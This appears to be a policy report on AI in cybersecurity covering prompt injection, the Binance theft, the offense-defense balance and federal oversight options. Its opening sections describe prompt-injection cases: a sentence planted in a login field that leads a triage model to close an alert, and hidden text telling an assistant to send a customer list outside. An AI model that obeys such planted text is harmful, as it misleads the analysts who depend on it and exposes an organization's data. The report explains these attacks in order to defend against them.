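Suppose the water utility uses a language model to review each night's failed logins. An attacker types a sentence addressed to the model into the username field. The login fails, but the system logs the sentence. The triage software later gives the model the log along with the utility's own instructions. If the model treats the attacker's sentence as an instruction, it may describe the attacker's activity as harmless and close the alert.

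The damage depends on what the tool can do. A tool that only writes summaries can mislead an analyst, who may still notice the odd entry, but one that can unlock accounts or send email could open the network or leak data. In *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, the South Korean lawyer 이 (2026) describes an assistant that summarizes a supplier's document and finds a hidden sentence telling it to send the customer list to an outside address. The assistant would be using an account and permissions the company had granted, so checking who is logged in would not reveal the problem.

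Databases once had a similar weakness, because programs mixed commands with text that users had typed. Developers can now prevent it by passing the two separately, so that the database never runs the users' text as a command. Language models have no equally firm boundary between instructions and other material, because they receive both as one sequence of tokens. They are also useful largely because they can follow requests in ordinary language wherever these appear. Developers train models to give some parts of the sequence more weight, which makes the models less likely to obey planted text but does not rule it out. The GAO wrote in 2025 that generative AI "cannot easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious instructions", and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology and others had found that no AI system can be fully secured.

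Filters help, but an attacker can keep trying. If a filter stops 99 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 300 has about a 95 percent chance of getting at least one through. Real attackers also learn from their failures. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and similar attacks. For most of these defenses, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, they succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. Newer models may resist attacks better, but testing them against a fixed list of attacks can't establish that they do.

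A more dependable approach is to assume that the model will sometimes follow instructions from the wrong text, and to limit what it can do when that happens. For example, a tool that reads failed logins doesn't need to be able to send email. Jennifer Franks, a GAO director, said in a webinar covered by MeriTalk that agencies should treat the model, its data, prompts and interfaces, and the actions that follow from its output as parts of the attack surface. Requiring human approval for serious actions also helps, if the approver sees the original evidence as well as the model's summary.

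### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance after using one of its internal AI tools to get closer to its wallets. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

The attack began in June, when an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who else worked on the wallets, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). In September they offered another engineer a job at a company that did not exist and sent a coding test containing malware.

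On October 20, the attackers used that engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to take control of systems belonging to two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers. They emptied five wallets of one cryptocurrency within four minutes, then moved on to others. By November 3, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion. In its *Security Incident Update* the day after the theft, Binance said it had found no evidence that the wallets' private keys had leaked. The attackers apparently did not need the keys, because they had reached a system that could order withdrawals.

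In *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were*, Landymore (2026) describes the AI tool as "hijacked", but news accounts of Binance's findings do not mention prompt injection. The attackers already controlled an engineer's computer, so they may have used the tool the same way the engineer could. If so, a filter for prompt injection would not have helped, but tighter limits on what the tool could access might have.

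In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs a security company, says the victim's AI tool was the only new element. The other steps included a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and Segal says "none of it required a model". It is unclear whether the AI tool was essential, because attackers with an engineer's computer and nine days might have found another way to reach the two developers. The case shows that an internal AI tool can be used in a major theft, but not how much of the loss resulted from it.

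Binance did not conclude that it should use less AI. It announced more investment in AI-enabled detection, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*.

### Private logs and unrepresentative data

Security logs may show when an employee started work, which medical website they visited at lunch and whom they emailed. They sometimes contain passwords that people typed into the wrong box. An organization that sends logs to an outside AI provider has to know how long the provider keeps them, who can read them and whether they will become training data. Removing names reduces the privacy risk, but analysts often need to know which account took each action.

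The records that make AI decisions auditable add to this problem. If a tool reads 10,000 alerts a day and the organization saves every input in full, the saved inputs become a second collection of sensitive data that an attacker could steal. One recommendation is to keep records of what an AI tool read and did, but to limit what they contain, how long the organization stores them and who can see them.

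The GAO lists insufficient data among defenders' difficulties, although GAO director Kevin Walsh called cybersecurity "perfect for AI" because of "the quantity of great data that we have", as GovCIO Media & Research reported. Both can be true because organizations have enormous numbers of events but few confirmed attacks. At the Illinois supercomputing center, roughly 11,500 alerts involved successful attacks, but they came from no more than seven separate break-ins. A model trained on those alerts would have thousands of examples but at most seven attackers' methods to learn from.

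A detector trained on one organization's data may also work poorly at another. One that learned normal behavior at a bank would probably misclassify activity at a university, where students log in at 3 a.m. and install their own software. Even within one organization, a detector can become outdated when staff move to a new email system. If an intruder was already in the network during training, the detector may have learned to treat the intruder's activity as normal.

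Sharing data between organizations would give developers more attacks to learn from. But a company that shares its logs exposes information about its staff and its weaknesses, so developers often struggle to get the most useful data.

### Cost, integration and skills

The cost of AI depends mostly on how much data it processes. Suppose a model costs a tenth of a cent per event. Processing all 10 million daily events in the earlier example would cost $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. If the organization sends the model only the 10,000 daily alerts, it could spend 5 cents on each and pay about $180,000 a year. These prices are hypothetical, and the totals leave out installation, testing and staff to check the results.

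Integration means connecting a tool to the systems that hold the evidence and fitting it into the way people work. The university analysts described earlier, for instance, rarely used their new agent until its developers made its evidence easier to check.

AI skills are also scarce among security staff. In a 2025 survey of more than 16,000 security professionals by ISC2, a professional association, 41 percent named AI as a pressing skill need. The organizations that most need outside help are often the least able to evaluate it. A small utility, for example, may have no one who can tell whether a vendor's test resembles its own network.

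### A fair comparison with people and older tools

Defenders of AI tools can reply that conventional software and human analysts also make mistakes. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The software was not generative AI, and its predictability did not help, because the same file caused the same kind of crash on one machine after another. In the Microsoft trial described earlier, professional analysts working without AI missed about a fifth of the malicious emails. Analysts can also judge the same alert differently at the start and end of a shift, and nobody can inspect the exact state of mind behind a past decision.

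People also follow planted instructions. The Binance engineer ran the fake coding test because of a convincing message, much as a model acts on a prompt injection. But people vary in what fools them, while every copy of a model may have the same weakness, so a message that fools a popular product might work at hundreds of its customers on the same day. Average error rates do not show whether failures will happen together like this.

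A fair trial would give the same alerts to analysts using their existing tools, to an AI tool alone, and to analysts using the AI tool. The alerts would contain attacks in roughly the proportion the organization normally sees, plus enough harmless simulated attacks to measure performance. Some alerts would include text meant to mislead the AI or the analysts, written by testers who know the defenses. Each approach would have the same budget, and the AI would judge each alert several times. The researchers would measure missed attacks, false alarms, and response time, and weight them by how much they harm that organization.

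Such a trial would have to be larger than those published so far. If analysts miss 20 percent of attacks and an AI tool would reduce that to 15 percent, researchers who test each attack with only one approach need about 900 attacks per approach to detect the difference reliably. A trial of that size is demanding for a single utility, but an industry association or a government laboratory could run one without waiting for real breaches.

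## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The GAO lists gains for attackers and defenders without weighing them against each other. Other organizations have weighed them, and their forecasts seem to conflict. In 2024, one think tank expected AI to favor defenders in the near term, while in 2026 the National Academies expected it to favor attackers. Many of these differences arise because the forecasts cover different periods, defenders or outcomes. The hardest disagreement to resolve is over whether organizations can let AI change their live systems without a person approving each step.

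Researchers call this the offense-defense balance, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the relative advantage between attackers and defenders. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) traces the term to military studies, where it refers to how much each side must invest to win. By that definition, AI can favor attackers even if it saves both sides money, as long as it saves attackers more.

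### Why attackers may gain more

An attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to protect every system all the time. The National Academies treats this as the basic imbalance in cybersecurity. Suppose the water utility from the earlier examples has 300 devices and accounts, each with a 1 percent chance of an overlooked weakness. If the weaknesses are independent, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one device or account has one. A human attacker might give up before finding it, but an AI agent can try all 300 with little effort.

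Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, made a different argument in a September 2026 NCSC post, *One does not simply defend agentically*. It begins with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face technical problems and defenders face political ones, meaning problems of money, priorities and blame. A better model doesn't solve problems such as getting a budget to replace an old server, or getting approval for a firewall change when nobody is sure what it might break, both examples from *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026).

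Attackers also get clearer feedback than defenders. According to Martin's account of the post, an exploit either works or doesn't, and automated tools handle such signals well. Defenders often can't tell whether an action worked, because a night without incident may mean that a new rule stopped an intruder or that nobody tried to get in.

Mistakes do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker whose agent fails 95 times out of 100 still has five break-ins, while a defender whose agent gets 95 out of 100 firewall changes right may have five outages, and managers will want to know who approved the changes. Chismon wrote that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defense that takes down the same systems, except that they can't reprimand an attacker.

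### Why defenders may gain more

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, was more optimistic about defenders. Its report *The Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity* (Tang, Saade and Kelly, 2024) concluded that AI offered defenders a significant near-term advantage, especially those who acted first and used their "home field". The report drew on published research, surveys and interviews with people in the industry. Google's charitable arm funded the work, and Google had argued earlier that year that AI could reverse the attackers' traditional advantage.

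Defenders have an advantage because they know and control their own systems. A software company can search its source code for flaws before releasing the product. A water utility has its own logs and can look up which machines it runs, while an intruder has to work this out from inside without attracting attention. The National Academies likewise thinks that defensive AI could become more powerful as defenders see more of their own systems, and that attackers would find this advantage hard to copy.

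An intruder usually has to do more than get in, so the claim that attackers need to succeed only once is also incomplete. If an intruder needs five more steps to reach a utility's billing database, and the utility has a 25 percent chance of noticing each one, it has a 76 percent chance of noticing at least one, assuming the chances are independent. Noticing helps only if someone responds before the intruder finishes, so faster attacks weaken the defenders' advantage.

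Software companies can also remove a flaw for everyone at once. If they find it before release, no customer has to install a patch. Chismon's objections apply much less to this work, because a crash is a clear signal and a failed experiment on a developer's test machine doesn't interrupt anyone's business. Defense is therefore a more technical problem for the companies that write software than for the organizations that run it.

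*Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on EU product security law, reports on 23 contests between AI agents. Defenders patched 54.3 percent of vulnerabilities, while attackers gained initial access in 28.3 percent of cases. The defenders' lead was no longer statistically significant when they also had to keep their systems available and prevent every intrusion. The paper calls this an equilibrium, but 23 contests are too few to rule out a moderate advantage for either side.

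### Early evidence from Project Glasswing

The best real-world evidence on what defenders gain comes from Project Glasswing. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large US organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview to search for flaws in their own software and in open-source software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 participants with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The Chinese firms had other AI tools, so the study measures the benefit of a better model, not of AI in general.

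Relative to the Chinese firms, the participants more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, from an average of 29 per participant per month to about 36 more than that. They also disclosed about 150 percent more high-impact vulnerabilities and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4 percent, but the number of exploited flaws did not change measurably compared with 26 large firms outside China. If disclosures rise from 29 to 65 and the number exploited stays the same, the share falls by 55 percent. Attackers were apparently not using most of the additional flaws. Fixing them may prevent later attacks, but a few months of data is too little to tell how many.

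Mosk describes the decline in the share of flaws exploited as suggestive, because a comparison based on only 13 participants may look more precise than it is. The study also has no data on when users installed the patches, and its measures of repair speed cover only flaws that became public. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. The study estimates about 470 additional disclosures a month for the 13 participants together. At that rate, publishing 10,000 would take almost two years. The two figures do not cover exactly the same organizations or kinds of flaws, but they suggest that repairs may be lagging behind discoveries.

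### Near term and long term

Most of the forecasts from 2026 agree that attackers have the advantage for now and that defenders could gain it later.

| Source | Near term | Longer term |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, October 2024 | Significant advantage for defenders | Further gains if investment continues |
| Richard Horne of the NCSC, April 2026 | Depends on how fast defenders adopt AI | AI can be a net benefit to security |
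| National Academies, June 2026 | Attackers are likely to benefit more | Defenders could gain the advantage with investment and coordination |
| CSIS, 2026 | Attackers could outpace defenders' existing processes | AI can transform defense with enough coordination |
| Dave Chismon of the NCSC, September 2026 | Attackers can use AI more freely | Agentic defense needs time and research |

Horne's position, as summarized in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), is compatible with Chismon's. Both work for the NCSC. Horne described what AI could eventually do for security if defenders adopt it at least as quickly as attackers, and Chismon explained why defenders can't yet adopt it that quickly.

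Tang and colleagues and the National Academies disagree partly because they wrote at different times. In October 2024, AI was "not yet unlocking novel capabilities", and the think tank listed attacks by AI agents as a development to watch. The "near term" in its forecast may have ended before the 2026 models arrived. But the forecast also depended on defenders moving first, and many didn't.

Defenders are not certain to win in any of the long-term forecasts. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, warned that attackers could gain a decisive advantage unless the government intervened. CSIS expects AI to help defenders only if government and industry organize its use. It wants Congress to require or reward searches for flaws, and the executive branch to decide which repairs are most urgent and to share patches that many organizations can use. A June 2026 executive order has already given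 the Treasury Department the lead on a clearinghouse to coordinate finding, checking and fixing software flaws. Without coordination, one power company may fix a flaw while others keep using the same vulnerable program.

### Large software makers and local utilities

Even if AI helps defenders on average, it may leave the weakest of them worse off. The participants in Project Glasswing include Google, Microsoft and Apple, which employ large security teams and control their own code. A local water utility doesn't have a large security team or control the code it uses.

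Custom software is a particular problem for defenders. Suppose a small factory runs a program that a contractor wrote ten years ago. Few attackers would have spent weeks studying a program with a single user. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents make such systems worth attacking because the attacks take much less human effort. If the contractor has gone out of business, the factory has no vendor to supply a patch.

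Some benefits do reach smaller organizations. CSIS points out that small businesses that move their data to cloud services can get the same standard of protection as large corporations, although their connections to the cloud remain a weak point. They can also benefit when someone else searches the software they use for flaws. According to Mosk, after Project Glasswing began, outside researchers who had previously worked only on participants' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in code from other vendors outside China. Part of the decline may continue an earlier trend, but the researchers apparently moved to software that the new model had not yet searched.

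Small organizations may face bigger obstacles than the price of the best models. *Certifying Ghosts* describes tests where a small model that a company can run on its own computers matched a leading model's results in defense. The company would still need someone to install the model, check its findings and replace old equipment. CSIS expects sectors with fewer resources to lag because they lack expertise and urgency as well as money. In November 2026, NCSC's *Cyber chief* similarly said that "tech on the cheap" had left British organizations exposed to AI that uncovers old weaknesses.

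### More attacks or more damage

Attacks can increase without total damage increasing, because total damage is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed and the average loss from each success. AI can raise some of these factors and lower others, as in this invented example for a group of organizations.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted attacks per year | 1,000 | 3,000 |
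| Share that succeed | 2% | 1% |
| Successful attacks | 20 | 30 |
| Average loss per success | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| Total damage | $10 million | $9 million |

Attackers make three times as many attempts and carry out 50 percent more successful attacks, but the damage falls by 10 percent because defenders detect intruders sooner and restore their systems faster. Attempts could also stay constant while damage rises, if AI helped a few skilled groups reach more valuable targets.

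Chismon expects the number of attacks to grow while automated defenses catch up. CSIS expects attacks to become more frequent and more severe. Mosk counted exploited flaws, which are a poor measure of frequency or severity because attackers can use one flaw against a single company or thousands. They can also break in with a stolen password, without exploiting a flaw.

### The forecasts and events in 2026

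In March 2026, three security leaders, including Kevin Mandia and Alex Stamos, warned of a "perfect storm" in which AI would favor attackers for two years (Otto, 2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*). The first large change was in defense. Patching surged over the summer, but observers had seen no comparable rise in attacks by September 22, according to Martin. Three weeks earlier, more than 100 organizations had warned that AI attacks could surge within months (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI, 100+ Firms Warn AI Cyberattacks Could Surge Within Months*). By October 30, security workers were facing what Sabin (2026) called a "barrage" of AI attacks in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*. Official reports of an increase followed.

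The warnings were therefore right about the direction of change, at least in the number of attacks. A plausible reason for the delay is that Anthropic gave Mythos to selected defenders first, while attackers had to rely on weaker models or find ways around restrictions. September may also have been less calm than it appeared, because investigators often discover attacks late. According to Mosk, among exploited flaws in Chinese products, the first public evidence of exploitation typically came 175 days after disclosure, compared with the same day for products from the Glasswing participants.

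The summer patches could not have stopped many of the attacks that autumn, because those attacks often relied on familiar weaknesses such as exposed credentials. Customers who reuse passwords remain vulnerable even after developers fix thousands of flaws in their code, so AI can make software safer and still increase break-ins in the same year.

### Disagreements that remain

The National Academies describes a future in which AI continuously searches for flaws, installs patches, detects intruders and responds to them. At that pace, people could not carefully approve every change. Chismon thinks no one has yet solved the problem of making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to use. The NCSC is trying to solve it with Cyber Shield, a planned system of AI agents for government networks and critical infrastructure. In the meantime, Chismon recommends starting with low-risk tasks, such as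 summarizing threat reports, and judging each further use partly by how many systems it could affect and how easily people could undo a mistake.

Better models may make fewer mistakes, but someone must still be accountable for the rest. The long-term case that defenders gain more is therefore strongest where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse.

Forecasters also disagree about how long defenders can keep a head start. The Glasswing results come from a period when attackers did not have the model. The National Academies expects restrictions on advanced models to give defenders time but not to last, and CSIS wrote that, by most assessments, China already had similar models or would develop them in slightly less than a year. A head start has lasting value only if developers use it to remove old flaws faster than they add new ones.

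## Options for controlling AI security tools

Seven of the GAO's 16 options concern how organizations buy, test and run AI security tools. Federal rules already cover much of the work on purchasing, testing, value and privacy, though with large exemptions. Requiring a person to approve consequential actions would change more, as would restricting some AI until someone certifies it. Human approval makes sense when a wrong action would do far more harm than a short delay, but it can be harmful when attacks move faster than reviewers. Certification would require tests that do not yet exist.

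### The rules federal agencies already follow

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued two memos on AI on April 3, 2025. The first, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), covers how agencies use AI. Its strictest requirements apply only to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, people's rights, health and safety, critical infrastructure or sensitive government information. An agency must test such a system before using it, write an impact assessment, and have someone who did not help develop the system review the assessment. It must then monitor the system, train its operators, and stop using it if it does not meet the requirements.

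The second memo, OMB director Vought's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers AI purchases. It applies to contracts that agencies put out for bids from about the end of September 2025 and to later renewals of older contracts.

| GAO option | Closest federal rule | What the option could add |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-based purchasing | Agencies judge early whether high-impact use is likely | Coverage of products that the rules exempt |
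| Validation of outputs | Testing before use and regular monitoring | The same checks for tools not classed as high-impact |
| Evaluation of value | Periodic evaluation where practicable | A firm requirement |
| Senior privacy role | Early involvement of privacy officials in purchases that involve personal data | Specific responsibility for AI, including tools already in use |
| Human authorization | Human oversight suited to high-impact uses | Approval of each consequential action |
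| Deterministic fallback | A fail-safe for high-impact uses where practicable | A working substitute for the AI |
| Restriction pending certification | The agency's own tests and approval | A certificate before use |

Neither memo applies to national security systems, such as the classified network that failed at the NSA in November. An agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements for high-impact AI, and small pilots are exempt from most of them. The purchasing memo also exempts commercial products with embedded AI if they are widely available to the public and have substantial functions that do not depend on AI. A firewall with an added AI assistant might be exempt.

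Agencies also decide for themselves which uses are high-impact. OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, but it has no general entry for security monitoring. The list also includes screening job applicants, when the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. Yet in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management said AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). An agency could similarly argue that an alert filter only supports its analysts, although this would be hard to defend if the filter closes alerts that nobody sees.

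These rules do not cover the local water utility in the earlier examples. The seven options would affect it only if a legislature or regulator imposed them or the utility adopted them itself.

### Buying tools and judging their value

A risk-based approach to purchasing matches the requirements to what a tool can access and do. After a quick check, the water utility could buy a tool that summarizes public threat reports. For a tool that can lock accounts, it should insist on a trial on its own network, narrow permissions and the right to return to an earlier version if the vendor changes the model after the sale. These requirements slow purchases, and small vendors may struggle with the paperwork.

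The purchasing memo already includes many of these terms. Contracts must let agencies evaluate a tool regularly, such as every three or six months. OMB also encourages agencies to make vendors undo updates that perform worse than required, and to consider asking for notice before vendors add AI features.

Such terms help only if the agency knows it is buying AI. The GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at four agencies. In one, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot the GSA had not asked for. Buying AI this way can be quick, but the GAO warned that without AI-specific terms, agencies risk unexpected costs and "model drift", a decline in reliability over time. None of the four agencies systematically recorded what it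 had learned from its purchases, so another agency could easily repeat a mistake. All four agreed to change this.

GSA has since introduced a standard contract clause on AI, which agencies can use before formal rulemaking (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). It was due to take effect on October 19 (Robles, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, 2026). The June draft covered data protection, intellectual property and ethical development when language models process government data (Venable, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, 2026). Data protection terms could stop a vendor from misusing an agency's logs, but they don't guarantee that its product detects attacks.

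Evaluating value means checking whether a tool is worth its full cost. Suppose an AI assistant costs $180,000 a year and saves each of 12 analysts a tenth of their time. If each analyst costs $120,000 a year, the saved time is worth $144,000, provided the analysts put it to good use. The assistant then has to prevent $36,000 in losses a year to break even. The organization needs to measure how long the work takes before it introduces the tool, because later estimates from memory are unreliable.

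OMB asks agencies to consider effectiveness, risk and running costs in such evaluations and, where practicable, to set criteria for when to stop using a system. It is best to set these criteria before buying, because a tool is harder to drop once staff have built their routines around it.

### Validation and the Homeland Security tool

Validation means checking a tool's outputs against cases with known answers. Before deployment, an agency has to collect realistic cases, label them correctly and decide how many errors of each kind it will accept. The purchasing memo requires agencies that run independent evaluations to use their own test data. That data should resemble the real data and be inaccessible to the vendor, so that the vendor can't tune its product to the test. The main burden is the expert time needed for labeling.

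A 2024 GAO review of the Department of Homeland Security shows how an agency can neglect this work. The department's public inventory of AI listed two uses for cybersecurity, but officials told the GAO that one was not AI. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps others defend their networks, was responsible for the other, a tool that looks for personal information so that the department does not share it unnecessarily.

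The GAO compared the department's management of the tool with 11 practices from its own framework for accountable AI. The department had fully implemented four, partly implemented five and not implemented two. It had not documented the sources of the data used to develop the tool or assessed whether the data were reliable. The review doesn't show how often the tool made mistakes. But if the data came mostly from one kind of document, for example, the tool might miss names and addresses in other kinds, and nobody could tell from the department's records that this was likely.

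The GAO made eight recommendations, and the department agreed with all of them. One concerned the inventory, and the others called for steps such as measuring the tool's performance consistently, documenting test methods and limitations, and monitoring the tool on a set schedule. The GAO's web page on the review lists all eight as open, which means the GAO has not confirmed that the department carried them out, though CISA may have done some of the work.

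Checking a tool during deployment is harder because nobody knows the right answers in advance. The triage filter in the earlier example closes about 9,500 alerts a day. Rechecking a random 1 percent of them, at 10 minutes each, would take two analysts all day. But the filter wrongly closes only about five real alerts a day, so the sample would include one about every 20 days, too rarely to show promptly that the filter has become worse. Regularly adding harmless simulated attacks gives faster results, though it only tests the filter on attacks the testers thought of.

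### A senior official for privacy

Security logs contain sensitive details about staff and the public. Under the privacy option, a senior official would decide which logs an AI tool may read, how long the vendor may keep them and who can see the tool's records. To do this well, the official would need technical advice and the authority to delay or stop a deployment.

Federal agencies already have senior privacy officials, and the purchasing memo requires their "early and ongoing involvement" when AI processes personal information. Contracts must also permanently bar vendors from training publicly or commercially available AI on an agency's nonpublic data unless the agency explicitly consents. Still, the GAO found that OMB's guidance does not fully address the major privacy risks of AI and recommended that OMB give agencies more direction, according to HSToday's *GAO*. Without that direction,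 another senior post may achieve little, because each official would have to work out the same answers separately.

The role would require a salary and cause some delay. It could also lead to conflict with security staff, who want detailed records in case they need to investigate a tool's mistake. A small utility could give the job to an existing manager or share an official with neighboring utilities.

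### When a person should approve an action

To require human authorization, an agency would have to list the actions its AI tools can take, decide which are consequential, and make sure someone with the right knowledge and authority is available to approve them. Requiring approval protects against a tool that misjudges an alert or follows instructions planted by an attacker. The main drawback is delay, which can be brief or very long.

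Suppose an AI tool at the water utility detects a possible attack and can either respond at once or wait for approval. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, F the cost of a wrongful action and D the cost of delay when the attack is real. Acting at once costs (1 − p) × F on average, because the action is wrong whenever there is no attack. Waiting costs p × D on average. Acting at once is therefore cheaper when

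p > F / (F + D)

The rule assumes that the reviewer eventually makes the right decision. The table applies the rule to four possible actions, using invented costs. The three right-hand columns give the probability above which the tool should act without waiting for the reviewer.

| Action | Cost if wrong (F) | Reviewer answers within a minute (D = $1,000) | Reviewer answers within an hour (D = $50,000) | Nobody answers until morning (D = $5 million) |
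|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | $200 | 17% | 0.4% | 0.004% |
| Cut a pump's remote connection | $2,000 | 67% | 3.8% | 0.04% |
| Shut down the billing server | $20,000 | 95% | 29% | 0.4% |
| Stop a water pump | $500,000 | 99.8% | 91% | 9% |

When D is $50,000, the tool should isolate a laptop even if the alert is very probably a false alarm, but it should stop a pump only if the attack is almost certainly real. In the earlier example, 16 percent of the alerts left after filtering were real. That would be enough to isolate a laptop or cut a remote connection, but not to shut down the server or stop the pump.

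Faster attacks make delay more harmful, so a lower probability of attack is enough to justify any given action. An intruder who needs two days to reach the billing database gives a reviewer time to study the evidence, but at the Illinois supercomputing center, the attacker downloaded files two minutes after getting in. A law requiring approval for every consequential action could therefore make some attacks worse, especially at night. Shutting down the billing server is consequential by most definitions, but if nobody will answer an approval request until morning, the tool should do it even when there is only a 1 percent chance that the attack is real.

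The utility can often avoid this choice by finding a less harmful action. Cutting the pump's remote connection may stop the attacker while the pump keeps running under local control. The tool could cut the connection automatically and leave the decision about the pump itself to a person.

The rule requires a reliable estimate of p, and a tool that reports 95 percent confidence may be right much less than 95 percent of the time. To be 95 percent sure that requests to stop a pump are right more than 91 percent of the time, the utility would have to see 32 correct requests in a row. Few utilities have experienced that many attacks on their pumps, so it is reasonable for now to have a person decide whether to stop a pump.

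The rule also treats each action separately. About 1 percent of the unfiltered alerts in the earlier example were real, which is above the 0.4 percent threshold for isolating a laptop. But there were 10,000 alerts a day, and isolating thousands of laptops would stop most work and cost far more than $200 per laptop. An attacker could also set off false alarms to make the utility disconnect its own equipment. Limiting the number of automatic actions per hour, and having a person take over once the limit is reached, would reduce both dangers.

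Human approval protects an organization only if the reviewer checks each request. If 95 of every 100 requests are justified, a reviewer who approves them all unread will be right 95 percent of the time, so the record will look good even though the review adds only delay. In the Microsoft trial described earlier, a wrong label from the AI made analysts much more likely to miss an attack. An organization can test whether reviewers are paying attention by occasionally adding an unjustified request. Sending reviewers fewer requests also helps them pay attention.

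Review also requires staff. Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes more than four full-time employees. If each request takes three minutes to review, that reviewer can handle 20 an hour, but an attack on 40 machines could produce 40.

Some agencies say they no longer have the staff to keep a human in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called doing so "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas was speaking about AI in general, and would let agents run without a person only if they had minimal privileges and the agency had analyzed its networks, kept a buffer zone between them and the outside world, and set up continuous monitoring. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, favored keeping humans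 involved. He compared using AI to giving a child a gun, because the person who does so remains responsible for the consequences.

These positions differ less than they seem to, because an agent with minimal privileges can do little damage, which keeps F low, and the GAO's option concerns only consequential actions. A shortage of reviewers is a good reason to automate the isolation of laptops but a weak reason to let an agent stop a pump, because having fewer staff also makes it harder to recover from a mistake.

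An agency could also have people approve a type of action in advance, such as letting a tool isolate up to 20 laptops an hour. This keeps someone accountable without delaying each response. Whether it would count as human authorization depends on how policymakers write the requirement. OMB's rules for high-impact AI would probably allow it, since they require suitable human oversight but not approval of each action.

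### A fallback that works without the AI

A fallback is a prepared way to keep a critical security function running when the AI doesn't work. An agency would have to identify those functions, write rules or manual procedures for them, decide when to switch over, and practice. In the GAO's definition, the reasons for switching include AI that is unavailable, has failed or produces results "inconsistent with its intended use". A tool that starts closing real alerts is harder to notice than an outage, so the agency needs validation to know when to switch.

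The fallback will usually do less than the AI. If the triage filter in the earlier example failed, 12 analysts would face about 10,000 alerts a day and could read fewer than 600. A simple rule could put alerts about the most important systems first, but most alerts would still go unread. The organization also pays to maintain two systems, and its staff can forget a manual procedure they never use.

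Predictable software can fail too, as the CrowdStrike update showed in 2024, so a fallback from the same vendor on the same computers may fail along with the main tool. OMB requires high-impact AI to have a fail-safe that minimizes significant harm. This is weaker than the GAO's option because a tool might meet the requirement by switching itself off, while a fallback has to keep doing the job. The GAO calls its option a "deterministic AI fallback", but OMB doesn't count a system as AI if it follows only rules written by people. Many fallbacks would therefore be exempt from OMB's testing requirements for AI, and agencies would have to test them under their ordinary software rules.

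### Certification without accepted tests

The strictest option would restrict "autonomous and nondeterministic AI" in consequential functions until someone has certified it. Policymakers would first have to decide whether the restriction applies to systems with both properties or with either one. If one property is enough, the restriction could cover simple rules that automatically block suspicious addresses, as well as language models that only advise analysts. If both are required, the restriction would not cover a harmful but predictable automatic tool.

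Users cannot know in advance how generative AI will behave, a problem that certification would address. The National Academies says the lack of "clear behavioral guarantees" is an obstacle to assessing risk. That lack also makes certification difficult. A certifier would have to specify which errors are acceptable, how often they may occur and which attacks the system must withstand, and would need tests to measure these things. Without accepted evaluation criteria, two certifiers could reach opposite verdicts on the same tool.

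A restriction "pending certification" could therefore last for years. Defenders would go without tools that might help them, while attackers could still use any AI they could get. The restriction is easiest to justify where a wrong action could injure people or cut off an essential service, and hardest where the AI takes only minor, reversible actions.

Updates are another problem for certification. If certification takes six months and a vendor releases a new version every month, the certified version will be six releases behind by the time the vendor gets the certificate. Letting vendors update certified tools freely would make the certificate unreliable, but certifying every update would be expensive and could delay improvements against new attacks.

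The closest existing federal process is the authorization to operate, which an AI system needs before deployment if it serves as an agency information system. A senior official decides whether the agency can accept the system's security risks. That official is named and responsible for the decision, but doesn't have to show that the AI's verdicts meet a common standard of accuracy.

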